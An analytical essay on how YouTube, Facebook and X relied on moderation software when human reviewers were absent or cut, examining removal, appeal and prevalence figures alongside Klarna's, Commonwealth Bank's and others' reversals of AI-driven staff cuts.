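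In the earlier example with the ten-to-one ratio, people reviewed videos between 0.02 and 0.42, so the software removed videos on its own only above 0.42. Without reviewers, it would also remove everything between 0.09 and 0.42, although each of those videos is more likely to be innocent than not. YouTube did not publish its thresholds, but its results fit this pattern. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000 in one quarter, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Child safety overtook spam as the most common reason for removal. That category included innocently posted dares and challenges that might endanger minors.

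YouTube's appeal to responsibility doesn't show which option was better, because a platform also has responsibilities to the people whose videos it removes. The choice is easier to defend for child safety than for something like harassment, where a missed violation is usually less serious and context matters more.

### How many removals were wrong

The counts in the first three rows below come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020), and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

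| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reinstatement rate | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

YouTube's blog post says removals more than doubled, but these counts show an increase of 87%. The claim would be true with TheWrap's lower first-quarter figure of 5.6 million, but the BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown* supports the higher count, at about six million. Removals were only 27% higher than in the second quarter of 2019, when YouTube removed 8,988,500 videos, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020).

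The share of removals known to be wrongful doubled, from about 0.7% to 1.4%. People appealed nearly the same share of removals as before, so almost all of the rise came from appeals succeeding more often. There were 159,000 more appeals and 120,000 more reinstatements than in the previous quarter. If the other appeals succeeded at the previous quarter's rate, about three-quarters of the additional ones must have succeeded.

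We can't calculate the true error rate from these figures, because uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals. If every unappealed removal was correct, 1.4% of all removals were wrong. If unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones, the error rate was about 50%, or more than five million videos. Neither assumption is likely. If one in five uploaders whose videos were wrongly removed appealed, the error rate was about 7%, and if one in ten did, it was about 14%.

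Even the doubling is uncertain, because uploaders had less reason to appeal. YouTube normally gives a channel a *strike*, a formal penalty, for breaking its rules and can terminate the channel after three. During the shortage, most automated removals carried no strike, so an uploader who lost an unimportant video might not have bothered to appeal. If the share of uploaders who appealed wrongful removals fell from 20% to 10%, for example, the true error rate would have risen from about 3% to 14%, a much larger increase than in the published figures.

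The counts also have smaller problems. Uploaders have 30 days to appeal, so some appeals in the second quarter concerned videos that YouTube had removed in the first. According to its own log, YouTube corrected its appeals total in June 2020 to exclude complaints about other actions, such as age restrictions.

### Making mistakes less costly

YouTube's most useful safeguard was its rule on strikes. YouTube did not issue a strike for a video removed without human review unless it had very high confidence that the video broke a rule. A wrongly removed video stayed offline until its owner won an appeal, but the mistake usually didn't bring the channel closer to termination. This lowers *a* in the cost rule, which makes it more reasonable for software to act alone.

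YouTube also assigned extra staff to appeals. It had warned in March that appeals would take longer, according to Techdirt's *YouTube Warns That, Thanks To Covid-19, It's Handing Over More Content Moderation*, so the extra staff may only have limited the delay.

The number of channels YouTube removed stayed at about two million a quarter. This is weak evidence that the strike rule worked, because more than 90% of those removals were for spam, scams or misleading content, and YouTube can terminate an account that exists mainly to break a rule without waiting for three strikes. Comment removals tripled from 694 million to 2.1 billion.

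### Whether the wider net caught more

The best evidence on whether viewers saw less harmful content is the *violative view rate*, YouTube's estimate of prevalence. It covers views of videos, excludes spam and depends on reviewers' judgments of a sample. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* gives these ranges:

| Quarter | Share of views on rule-breaking videos |
|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 0.16–0.18% |
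| January–March 2020 | 0.17–0.20% |
| April–June 2020 | 0.18–0.21% |
| July–September 2020 | 0.15–0.17% |
| October–December 2020 | 0.16–0.18% |

The share of views that went to rule-breaking videos did not fall when YouTube almost doubled its removals. It may have risen slightly, though the ranges for the first two quarters of 2020 overlap. The extra removals may still have helped, because the share might have risen much more if YouTube had limited enforcement to what its reviewers could handle. Without reviewers, YouTube apparently needed many more removals to keep viewers' exposure about the same.

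YouTube first published the measure in April 2021. A YouTube product director neither committed to an external audit nor ruled one out, Reuters reported (Dave, 2021, *YouTube discloses prevalence of rulebreaking videos for first time*). Google later hired a statistician to examine the method. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, called the method "thoroughly sensible". His assessment supports the sampling method but not the individual judgments of YouTube's reviewers.

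Outside research also found many missed violations. Knuutila and others at the Oxford Internet Institute identified 8,105 videos from October 2019 to June 2020 that contained false information about the coronavirus. YouTube took an average of 41 days to remove the videos for which they had data. The study combines the months before and after March, so it can't show whether the shortage of reviewers slowed removal. It does show that a policy of removing too much overall can still miss particular kinds of content.

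### The reviewers' return in September

On 20 September 2020 the *Financial Times* reported that YouTube was using more human moderators again. *Why YouTube Had To Replace AI With Humans For Pandemic Content Moderation* (Low, 2020) reproduces much of the article. YouTube had about 10,000 people filtering content, and only some of them had stopped work. Tubefilter asked how many reviewers YouTube had sent home and how many had returned, but its report gives no figures.

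Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that the software was good at finding potentially harmful videos but often not so good at deciding which to remove. He said trained people made "more nuanced" decisions, especially about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. He also said YouTube had knowingly accepted more removals because machines could not be as precise as people.

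These reasons support having software search and people decide. They don't support human review of every removal, and Mohan did not propose that. Claire Wardle of First Draft, a non-profit that worked on misinformation, told the newspaper that software was very far from making sense of something like a rambling three-hour conspiracy video. That objection is weaker now that language models can process a long transcript, but judging what a coded phrase means to a particular audience is still harder.

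Mohan defended the software mainly for its speed. He said that more than half of the removed videos had received no views before YouTube took them down, and more than 80% had received fewer than ten. The BBC reported a slightly lower figure, with three-quarters of the videos receiving ten views or fewer.

But YouTube had acted at least as quickly before the shortage. Among removed videos that its software had flagged first, 64.7% had no views in the last quarter of 2019, and 80.5% had none in the second quarter of that year. The older figures leave out videos first flagged by people, but the omission makes little difference because software found 95% of the videos removed in the second quarter of 2020. The kinds of videos had changed, which might explain some of the gap. Still, these figures give no sign that sending reviewers home made enforcement faster. Software can find a video within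 seconds whether or not a person makes the final decision, and much of the benefit Mohan described comes from finding it early.

### Facebook's opposite results

Facebook sent all its content reviewers home in March. It then tried to let as many as possible work remotely while its software took over more of the reviewing. Some full-time employees who normally trained and managed the reviewers took on more of the most serious cases.

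Guy Rosen, the Facebook executive in charge of enforcing the company's rules, reported in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020) that the results differed sharply by category. The table shows how many items the company acted on, including in the quarters after many reviewers had returned. The early self-harm figures come from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020), and the rest from Facebook's own reports.

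| Items acted on in 2020 | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, Facebook | 1.7 million | 0.9 million | 1.3 million | 2.5 million |
| Suicide and self-harm, Instagram | 1.3 million | 0.3 million | 1.3 million | 3.4 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million | 26.9 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 0.8 million | 3.3 million | 6.5 million | 6.6 million |

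In the second quarter, Facebook acted on 46% less self-harm content and Instagram on 79% less. Instagram's action on child nudity and sexual exploitation also fell by about half, to roughly 480,000 items, but Facebook's rose from 8.6 million to 9.5 million. Facebook also acted on more terrorism content, up from 6.3 million items to 8.7 million.

Facebook doesn't seem to have followed one policy for all content. Tubefilter, citing the news site Protocol, wrote that Facebook had apparently chosen to remove too little while YouTube chose to remove too much, but Facebook more than doubled its action on hate speech in the same quarter.

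### Why the same shortage had different effects

On Facebook's August 2020 press call, a reporter asked Rosen why software had trouble with the most harmful content when it seemed to handle hate speech so well. Rosen answered that much of the self-harm and child exploitation material was too graphic for people to review at home with family around. Facebook therefore had to bring a small number of reviewers back into offices, where it could control the surroundings (Facebook, 2020).

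Reviewers also supplied the matching software with confirmed violations so that it could remove copies of them. Suppose reviewers confirm 100 new images in a week and the software finds and removes 50 copies of each, or 5,000 in total. If reviewers can confirm only 20 images, the software will remove 1,000 copies, which is 80% fewer, even though it works as well as before.

This also suggests why action on child exploitation didn't fall everywhere. Software can keep removing copies of material that reviewers confirmed long ago, so removals would fall less, at least for a while, on a platform where most violations are old images than on one where most are new. Facebook didn't publish the figures needed to test this explanation.

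Enforcement against hate speech depended less on reviewers because Facebook had already begun to automate more of it. The company expanded automation in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian early in the year, and then in English, Spanish and Burmese. Software found 95% of the hate speech Facebook acted on in the second quarter, up from 89%. The shortage of reviewers may have sped up this work, but Rosen attributed most of the increase to better detection rather than to the reviewers' absence.

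The effect of losing reviewers therefore depends on what the system does by default with items that nobody reviews. Having fewer reviewers leads to more missed violations if the system leaves those items online, and to more false removals if it takes them down. YouTube changed this default for many videos, and Facebook seems to have had different defaults for different categories.

### Appeals that Facebook could not offer

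YouTube still had people review appeals, but Facebook often did not. Facebook users could say they disagreed with a decision, but the company warned them that it probably wouldn't review the content again. Its teams looked for patterns in these complaints and restored some posts. Gizmodo reported that appeals fell almost to zero in every category.

As a result, many of Facebook's automated removals in this period were closer to full automation than YouTube's. Users could not be sure that a person would review a removal, either before or after it happened. Because there were almost no appeals, outsiders also had no useful reinstatement rate for hate speech, just as Facebook's actions against it more than doubled.

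Facebook restored many posts without an appeal, including 533,000 that it had removed as terrorism content and 135,000 as organised hate. The terrorism restorations were equal to about 6% of the terrorism content it acted on that quarter. Restorations on this scale suggest that staff reversed decisions on large groups of similar posts, which is evidence that people were still checking the system in some way. These figures can't be compared directly with YouTube's 1.4%, which counts only videos whose owners appealed.

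Missed violations were hard to measure as well. Facebook could not calculate the prevalence of violent or adult content on its main platform for the second quarter because it had prioritized removing harmful posts over some of its measurement work. For self-harm content, it said only that violations made up less than 0.05% of views. The true figure could have doubled, for example from 0.02% to 0.04%, and still been below that limit.

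### What changed as people came back

By August most of Facebook's reviewers were working again, largely from home. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) shows that the number of items acted on at Instagram in the third quarter returned to 1.3 million for self-harm and about one million for child nudity and exploitation. Action on self-harm content rose much further on both Facebook and Instagram in the fourth quarter, and Rosen (2021) attributed the rise to "increased reviewer capacity" in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020*.

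Facebook's numbers fell most in the categories that it said relied on people, and they recovered when reviewers returned. This is the best evidence in either company's figures that the missing reviewers mattered. Their return doesn't fully explain the later increase on Instagram, to more than twice the level of early 2020. Facebook was still short of reviewers but was giving self-harm content priority, so it may have assigned more of their time to it than before the pandemic.

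The evidence from Facebook is less convincing. The number of self-harm items Facebook acted on had already dropped from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020. The reviewers went home only near the end of that quarter, so their absence, which Facebook later used to explain the count, can account for only a small part of the drop.

The number of hate speech items Facebook acted on, by contrast, stayed at about 22 million in the third quarter and rose to 26.9 million in the fourth, so the return of reviewers did not reverse the growth in automation. If the software had been removing many innocent posts for lack of human checks, bringing reviewers back might have reduced the count. But the count could also have stayed high because Facebook left the same automatic system in place. The counts don't show how many removals were correct.

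Several other changes make before-and-after comparisons unreliable. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q4 2021* (2021), the transcript of a press call in February 2021, describes many of them:

- New classifiers increased detection. Better analysis of comments helped raise action on bullying on Facebook from 3.5 million items in the third quarter to 6.3 million in the fourth.
- The material that users posted changed. A child exploitation item that spread widely could raise one quarter's count, and the count would fall when people stopped sharing it.
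- The rules changed. Facebook banned Holocaust denial and widened its policy on dangerous groups, so some posts became violations that had not been violations before.
- Technical faults affected the counts. An error in a matching system from mid-November led Facebook to miss child exploitation content, which it later had to find and remove.

Changing the threshold for removal can raise or lower removal counts, just as better or worse software can. YouTube acknowledged removing more borderline videos for child safety and extremism, so its higher counts in those areas are weak evidence of how much harmful material people uploaded. Neither YouTube nor Facebook published enough about its thresholds to separate the effect of such changes from changes in the content.

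Lockdown probably changed behaviour too. A French journalist suggested to Rosen that people stuck at home might have posted more hate speech. Rosen replied that prevalence was the right measure and that Facebook did not yet have it for hate speech. The first estimate, for the third quarter, was that hate speech made up 0.10% to 0.11% of views. It fell to 0.07% to 0.08% in the fourth quarter, but Facebook credited this mainly to changes in how it ranked posts in the News Feed. Showing hate speech to fewer people lowers its prevalence even if nobody reviews or removes the posts.

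YouTube's violative view rate fell in the third quarter of 2020, but the reviewers' return is unlikely to account for the whole fall. The *Financial Times* reported their return only ten days before the quarter ended, though some may have come back earlier. Later in the year, YouTube removed nearly 171,000 channels for hate speech in one quarter, about three times as many as in the previous one, and attributed the rise to better detection technology.

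Facebook's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews some of the company's decisions, recommended that Facebook tell users whether a person or software had reviewed their content. Without that information, users can't know whether they would be asking for a first human review or a second. Monika Bickert, who led the writing of Facebook's rules, said in February 2021 that providing it would take considerable time and effort.

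### YouTube's present division of work

YouTube says its software now acts alone only at high confidence, which is close to how it divided work between software and reviewers before the pandemic. Google says a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision hears each appeal about a removed video. In March 2025 YouTube also began giving some videos an extra check, which a person may do, before deciding whether they could carry advertising. That decision can take up to 24 hours.

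The number of removals has since passed its 2020 peak. TBS's *Countries with the highest YouTube video removals* reports about 12.14 million in the third quarter of 2025, of which software had flagged 11.89 million, or 98%. A video counts as automatically flagged even if a reviewer then watched it and made the decision, so the figure doesn't show what share of removals software decided or how often YouTube follows its stated policy.

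The appeal figures are also easy to misread. In the third quarter of 2022, YouTube removed 5.6 million videos, received about 271,000 appeals and reinstated about 29,000, according to ThePrint's *YouTube removed 5.6 million videos during July-September for violating community guidelines* (2022). In a later quarter, probably the last of 2024, it removed about 9.5 million videos, received 482,000 appeals and reinstated 72,000.

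| Period | Removals appealed | Reinstatement rate | Reinstated share of all removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2020 | 2.7% | 25% | 0.7% |
| Second quarter of 2020 | 2.9% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Third quarter of 2022 | 4.8% | 11% | 0.5% |
| Later quarter, probably late 2024 | 5.1% | 15% | 0.8% |

The reinstatement rate in the last row is well below the rate before the shortage, but YouTube reinstated about the same share of all removed videos because people appealed nearly twice as often. The violative view rate is a clearer sign of improvement. By the end of 2024 it had fallen to between 0.08% and 0.09%, about half its 2020 level. YouTube changed its software, rules and methods several times over that period, so the reviewers' return can't be credited with all of the improvement.

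Recent disputes have been more about whole channels than single videos. In 2025 YouTube terminated several large channels, including one called Enderman. According to It's FOSS, a site that covers open-source software, YouTube had allegedly linked them by mistake to an unrelated Japanese account banned for copyright strikes. YouTube reinstated the channels after public pressure and said automation had not caused the terminations.

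It's FOSS doubts YouTube's general account of its review process. It argues that people could not have watched videos lasting several minutes and rejected the appeals as quickly as some users reported. The suspicion is reasonable, but a reviewer who approved the system's conclusion without watching the video could be just as fast.

The same problem could arise when software mistakenly links two accounts. If an employee accepted the link without checking it, YouTube could truthfully say that a person had made the decision, even though the error began with the software.

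These mistakes can be harmful even if they are rare. When YouTube terminates a channel, it removes all of the channel's videos. Google lists 4,822,176 channel removals in one quarter. Most channels removed in 2020 were connected with spam or scams, and the same may be true now. But if only one removal in a thousand was wrong, about 4,800 channels would have been wrongly removed in three months, and few of their owners could attract as much public attention as Enderman did.

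## Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and X: staff brought back after cuts

YouTube never published how many reviewers it brought back in 2020. Numbers are also scarce for the firms that journalists have since described as rehiring people after replacing them with software. Three well-known examples are Klarna (a Swedish payments company), Commonwealth Bank (Australia's largest lender) and X (formerly Twitter).

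Of the three companies, only X cut people who review content. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank cut back on customer service staff, whose work involves answering questions rather than judging posts. Their cases are useful for moderation because a customer-service bot also handles simple cases alone and leaves harder ones to people, and the company has to work out how well it performs. Mistakes are easier to notice in customer service because a customer who gets a bad answer can ask again, while a missed violation may never lead to a complaint.

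| | Klarna | Commonwealth Bank | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| What software took over | Two-thirds of customer-service chats | Simple calls to an enquiries line | Some moderation decisions |
| People cut | The equivalent of 700 outsourced agents | 45 roles | 1,213 safety staff, including contractors |
| What the firm said went wrong | Too much attention to cost had lowered quality | It had misjudged which roles it needed | No publicly admitted failure |
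| Documented return | Two agents in a pilot | 45 staff offered their roles back, number who stayed unknown | 77 more moderators, after a fall of about 1,000 |

### What Klarna's assistant took over

Klarna announced the first month's results of its AI customer-service assistant in February 2024. The assistant runs on OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's page *Klarna*, it had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their problems in less than 2 minutes, compared with 11 before, and made 25% fewer repeat inquiries. They were about as satisfied as customers who dealt with people. Klarna expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million that year.

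Klarna had no customer-service agents of its own to dismiss. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said that outside companies supplied them and that Klarna's average need had fallen from 3,000 agents to just over 2,000. According to Customer Experience Dive, a trade site, he later said nobody had lost a job because the suppliers moved the agents to other work, though Klarna was poorly placed to know this because it didn't employ them.

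The assistant handled two-thirds of the chats but replaced less than a quarter of the agents. One reason may be that customers also used other channels, such as the phone. Another is that the assistant probably got the questions that were quickest to answer. Siemiatkowski gave the example of a common question, where a customer asks whether they have paid.

If the assistant did get the easy questions, the fall from 11 minutes to 2 overstates the time it saved. Suppose two-thirds of questions are easy and take a person 6 minutes, while the rest are hard and take 21, for an average of 11. An assistant that answers the easy ones in 2 minutes saves 4 minutes on each, not 9. Similarly, if customers with easy questions are normally happier, an assistant that gets mostly easy questions should have higher satisfaction scores than people do, and a tie would suggest it handles those questions slightly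 worse. A platform would make the same mistake if it compared its software's precision on obvious spam with its reviewers' precision on borderline jokes.

The fall in repeat inquiries is somewhat better evidence because it suggests that the answers solved customers' problems, though customers who gave up would also have stopped asking.

### Klarna's new human agents

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the cost-cutting had gone too far. He said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was "lower quality". According to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), a reprint of the Bloomberg article, Klarna wanted customers always to be able to speak to a person. It had begun a pilot, with two agents live so far, in which agents logged in from home and chose when to work, as Uber drivers do.

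Many news outlets took this as an admission that the chatbot had failed, which may be partly right, but Siemiatkowski was also talking about the quality of human support. He hoped the new agents would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced agents Klarna still used, so the plan was largely to swap one group of people for another. Customers already had the option of a human agent, which Siemiatkowski had called important in the CBS interview a year earlier.

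A Klarna spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was still not replacing employees who left, and that the freelance customer-service agents were the exception.

A week after the Bloomberg interview, Siemiatkowski said the headlines about a retreat were wrong. *Klarna CEO* (Kantrowitz, 2025) quotes him as saying that the assistant was handling about 1.3 million errands a month, the work of about 800 people. It had also taken on harder questions that it could not answer at launch, such as why Klarna had refused someone a service.

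These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. In 2024, Klarna equated 2.3 million conversations a month with the work of 700 agents, or about 3,300 conversations each. In 2025, it equated 1.3 million errands with the work of 800 agents, or about 1,600 each. Klarna may count errands and conversations differently, or the harder questions may take up more of an agent's time. Either way, the number of "equivalent agents" is an estimate that depends on Klarna's method, and it doesn't directly measure how many people left or came back.

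By the third quarter of 2025, the estimate had risen to 853 agents, and Klarna put the savings at $60 million. But Customer Experience Dive reported that customer service and operations cost $50 million that quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. Klarna's active users had grown by 32% over the same period, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. The savings claim depends on what Klarna would otherwise have spent, which outsiders can't check.

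Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the site that Klarna had "overpivoted" to cost. She said customers had complained of generic answers and an assistant that could not handle complicated questions. Klarna said satisfaction had not dropped after the launch. Both could be true, because average satisfaction can hold steady while a minority of customers are served badly. If satisfaction among the 5% of customers with the hardest problems fell from 80 points to 40, the average would fall by only 2 points, and a small rise among the other customers could offset that.

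Klarna was also preparing to sell shares to the public during this period, and did so in September 2025, which is a reason to distrust both the boasts and the change of tone. Leggett wondered how much the planned sale had influenced the way the company presented its savings.

Siemiatkowski said in early 2026 that customers' satisfaction with the new agents was "through the roof", but Klarna did not say how many there were. The only documented number is still the two agents in the pilot. He described human service as a future "VIP experience", with AI as the cheap version that everyone gets. Computer Weekly reported that Klarna's workforce had shrunk from about 5,500 to below 3,000, and Siemiatkowski expects it to be under 2,000 by 2030. Those totals probably leave out freelance and outsourced agents, so they can't show how many people returned to customer service.

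### Commonwealth Bank's 45 roles

Commonwealth Bank put a voice bot on its customer enquiries line in 2025. The bank said the bot would automate simple queries, according to Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025). In July it announced 90 job cuts, and the Cootamundra Herald reported that the bot accounted for 45 of them.

The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but members of the Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phone. In early August the union took the bank to Australia's workplace relations tribunal, complaining that it had not been open about call volumes, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

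The two sides may have been measuring different things. If customers made 3,000 more calls a week and the bot dealt with 2,000 of them, the bank could say that the bot had taken 2,000 calls away from staff, even though staff were answering 1,000 more than before. The number of staff a firm needs depends on the calls the bot doesn't handle.

Even if the bot did save 2,000 calls a week, as the bank said, that alone would not have justified cutting 45 roles. If each person worked 38 hours a week, the 45 staff worked 1,710 hours, or about 51 minutes for each of the 2,000 calls. At a more plausible 10 minutes a call, the bot would have saved about 333 hours, the work of about nine people. Allowing for the time staff spend waiting between calls might raise that to 12 or 13. The bank may have expected the bot to take many more calls later, or to shorten the ones that reached staff, but it did not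 say so publicly in its defence.

On 21 August the bank reversed the 45 cuts. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were therefore not redundant. It apologised to the staff and let them keep their roles, move to another job in the bank or leave. It did not publish how many chose each option.

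Later accounts often go further than the bank did. Thubron, in *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI*, writes that the bot could not do the job as well as a person and that this led to more calls. The bank admitted a different mistake, misjudging how many people it needed. The union claimed that calls rose, but that doesn't show that the bot caused the rise. "Rehired" is also doubtful, because the bank offered people the chance to stay in their current roles about a month after announcing the cuts, so many of them had probably never left.

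Commonwealth Bank's staff, unlike Klarna's outsourced agents, had a union that could take the dispute over call numbers to a tribunal. Customers had no comparable way to object to the bot. The union's ability to challenge the bank was useful, even though the reversal came late for the staff. *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, in The Nightly, quotes the union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, as saying they had already endured "weeks of unnecessary stress".

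Before a platform cuts its reviewers, it should run the software for some time and then measure how many cases still reach people and how long those cases take. If the software handles mainly the quick cases, the number of reviews will fall faster than the hours of work.

### X after the cuts of 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. The following month, many of its outsourced moderators found out over a weekend that they had lost their jobs (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2022, *Elon Musk fires outsourced content moderators who track hate and harmful posts*). In December, the new head of trust and safety, Ella Irwin, told Reuters that the company was relying heavily on automation, had dropped some manual reviews, and preferred limiting the spread of some posts to removing them. She said it was also restricting hashtags and search terms linked to child exploitation, even when people used them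 innocently (Reuters, 2022, *Twitter exec says moving fast on moderation, as harmful content surges*).

That last measure resembles YouTube's choice in 2020 to accept more false removals in the most serious categories. But YouTube was responding to a temporary staff shortage, while Twitter had chosen to reduce its staff.

Twitter continued to use human moderators. After Twitter made further cuts in its Dublin and Singapore offices, Irwin said that thousands of people still worked on content moderation and that the teams doing the daily work had lost no one in that round, according to The Express Tribune's *Twitter further cuts staff overseeing global content moderation*. The cuts included staff who worked on global appeals. Cuts to appeals staff can matter more than their size suggests when software makes more of the first decisions.

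The most detailed figures come from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, which in June 2023 used its legal powers to make X answer questions. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) covers January 2022 to May 2023. The percentages below come from eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*.

| Staff, after the October 2022 purchase | Change |
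|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff | down by a third |
| Safety engineers | down 80% |
| Moderators employed directly | down by more than half |
| Public policy staff | down almost 80% |

X lost 1,213 trust and safety staff, including contractors, according to the South China Morning Post's *Elon Musk’s X tells watchdog it has shed 1,000 ‘safety’ staff*. If they were about a third of the total, well over 2,000 remained.

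X cut its engineers much more deeply than its safety staff as a whole, which is surprising for a company that said it was relying more on automation. Automated moderation needs fewer reviewers, but not necessarily fewer engineers to test and adjust it.

X also told eSafety that it had become slower to respond. Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that response times were 20% longer for hateful tweets and 75% longer for hateful direct messages, and that users waited up to 28 hours for an answer to their reports. X had no full-time staff who dealt only with hateful conduct.

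X's response times are better evidence of harm than either customer-service case, because the company itself gave a regulator before-and-after figures. The staff cuts may not have caused the whole delay, though. X had also reinstated thousands of banned accounts, and if those accounts attracted more reports, the queue would have grown even with the old staff. Response times also don't show whether X's decisions became less accurate.

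### The 100 moderators in Austin

In January 2024, a few days before a US Senate hearing on child sexual exploitation online, X announced a "Trust and Safety center of excellence" in Austin, Texas. It aimed to hire 100 full-time moderators there (Wagner, *Elon Musk's X vows 100-person content moderation office in Texas*, 2024). They would focus on child abuse material, and X hoped to have hired them all by the end of the year (Reuters, *Musk's X aims to hire 100 content moderators in Austin*, 2024).

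Fortune (2024) traced the plan for the Austin office back to the spring of 2023, when X wanted a small team of its own instead of a large number of contractors. Despite the timing, X therefore does not seem to have invented the plan for the hearing. The office looks more like part of the same reorganisation as the cuts than a reversal of them.

European law requires X to publish how many moderators it has, so outsiders can compare the announcement with later totals. X listed 2,294 moderators in its first report, in late 2023, and 1,849 in the next, according to Social Media Today's *Does X now have a lot fewer moderators than other apps*. EUbusiness' *Brussels asks X for answers on content moderation* reports that the drop prompted the European Commission to ask X for internal documents about its moderation resources.

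| X's report to the EU | People in content moderation | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 2,294 | |
| Next report, 2024 | 1,849 | −19% |
| April–September, probably 2024 | 1,275 | −31% |
| October 2025 | 1,352 | +6% |

The numbers appear to be global, since X says these staff do not work only on the EU. The total fell by about 1,000 during the period when X was supposed to be hiring 100 moderators in Austin. It is unclear from the totals whether X hired all 100 and cut other staff, or hired only some of the 100.

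The last row shows an increase of 77 people. Social Media Today presented the new total of 1,352 as a further reduction because it compared it with the earlier figure of 2,294. Both comparisons are correct, but the more recent one shows whether people are coming back. The increase is too small to count as a restoration, since it replaced fewer than one in ten of the moderators lost since late 2023.

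An announcement of 100 hires also doesn't show that staffing has recovered unless we know how many people left. Of the 1,275 moderators X reported, 422 had been in their current role for less than a year. Some may have moved from other jobs in the company, but X and its contractors were probably taking on several hundred new moderators a year while the total fell.

The total also does not show which posts people could competently judge. English was the main working language for 1,117 of the 1,275, compared with 69 for German, 67 for French and one for Italian. Another two had Italian as a second language, and one had Polish. X says it hires according to the languages most common in the reports its moderators review. A platform could therefore add staff and still have no useful human review in some countries.

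X's classifiers currently send some posts to a person for review before any action and act alone on others, depending on the model's past accuracy. Before X launches an automated rule, people check a sample of the posts it would catch. After launch, engineers watch for sudden changes in the number of detections, complaints and successful appeals. This monitoring should reveal a rule that starts removing many innocent posts. It is much less likely to reveal missed violations, because a classifier that gradually stops recognising a new kind of abuse may cause no sudden change in these numbers.

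### Ford and IBM in 2026

Two companies featured in many stories about rehiring in 2026, and neither is a straightforward reversal.

Ford said in June that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years, after AI quality-control tools performed worse than expected. Some were former Ford employees and others had worked for suppliers. But as IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* points out, Ford has not said that it dismissed all of them because of AI, and promotions don't add staff.

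Charles Poon, a vice president of hardware engineering at Ford, explained the failure by saying that AI is only as good as the information used to train it, and that the company had paid too little attention to what its most experienced engineers knew. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* reports that Ford then came first among mainstream brands in a 2026 survey of new-car quality, its best result in 16 years. The engineers may well have helped, but a carmaker changes many things in three years, and Ford also credits AI with part of the improvement.

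IBM plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026. Its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said the reason is that a company that stops recruiting beginners will have no experienced staff in three to five years. IBM has not said that its AI assistant for personnel questions failed. The assistant resolves 94% of routine queries, and people handle the remaining 6%.

Moderation could have the same problem. Reviewers learn a policy partly by deciding easy cases. If software handles all of those, a platform may eventually struggle to find people who can judge the hard ones or tell when the software is wrong.

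### How common reversals are

The figures provide much weaker evidence than the headlines suggest for the popular account that many firms replaced people with AI, regretted it and hired them back.

The most widely quoted figure comes from a survey of about 2,000 US hiring managers by Robert Half, a staffing firm. According to the first of the two IBTimes UK articles, 32% of the managers surveyed said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for it. The second article opens by describing the 32% as a share of only those managers who had cut a job because of AI.

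The difference is large. If 800 of the 2,000 managers had cut a role, 32% of all managers would be 640 people, or 80% of those who had made a cut, while 32% of the 800 would be only 256. The figure is probably a share of everyone surveyed, because the first article gives it that way and the second later does too.

On either reading, the survey counts managers whose organisation restored at least one role. An organisation that cut 100 roles and restored one would count the same as one that restored all 100. The survey also relies on managers to judge whether AI was the main reason for a cut, and a staffing firm has a commercial interest in finding that companies need to hire. The reasons managers gave for rehiring are still plausible. The most common was knowledge of the organisation that AI could not replace (40%), followed by a greater need for human oversight or quality control than expected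 (38%).

Orgvue, a workforce analytics company, found that 39% of the business leaders it surveyed had made staff redundant because of AI. Of these, 55% admitted to wrong decisions, which is about 21% of all the leaders surveyed. Some may have regretted choosing the wrong people or moving too quickly, rather than cutting jobs at all, and admitting a wrong decision doesn't mean that the firm hired anyone back.

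Forrester predicted in 2025 that firms would quietly reverse about half of the layoffs they attributed to AI. Gartner, another research firm, expects that by 2027 half of the companies that blamed job cuts on AI will rehire people for similar work, often under new job titles. Yet IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*, citing CNBC, states as fact that around half of the companies that replaced employees with AI have had to reverse course at a cost. The similar figures suggest that journalists may have repeated a forecast as a finding.

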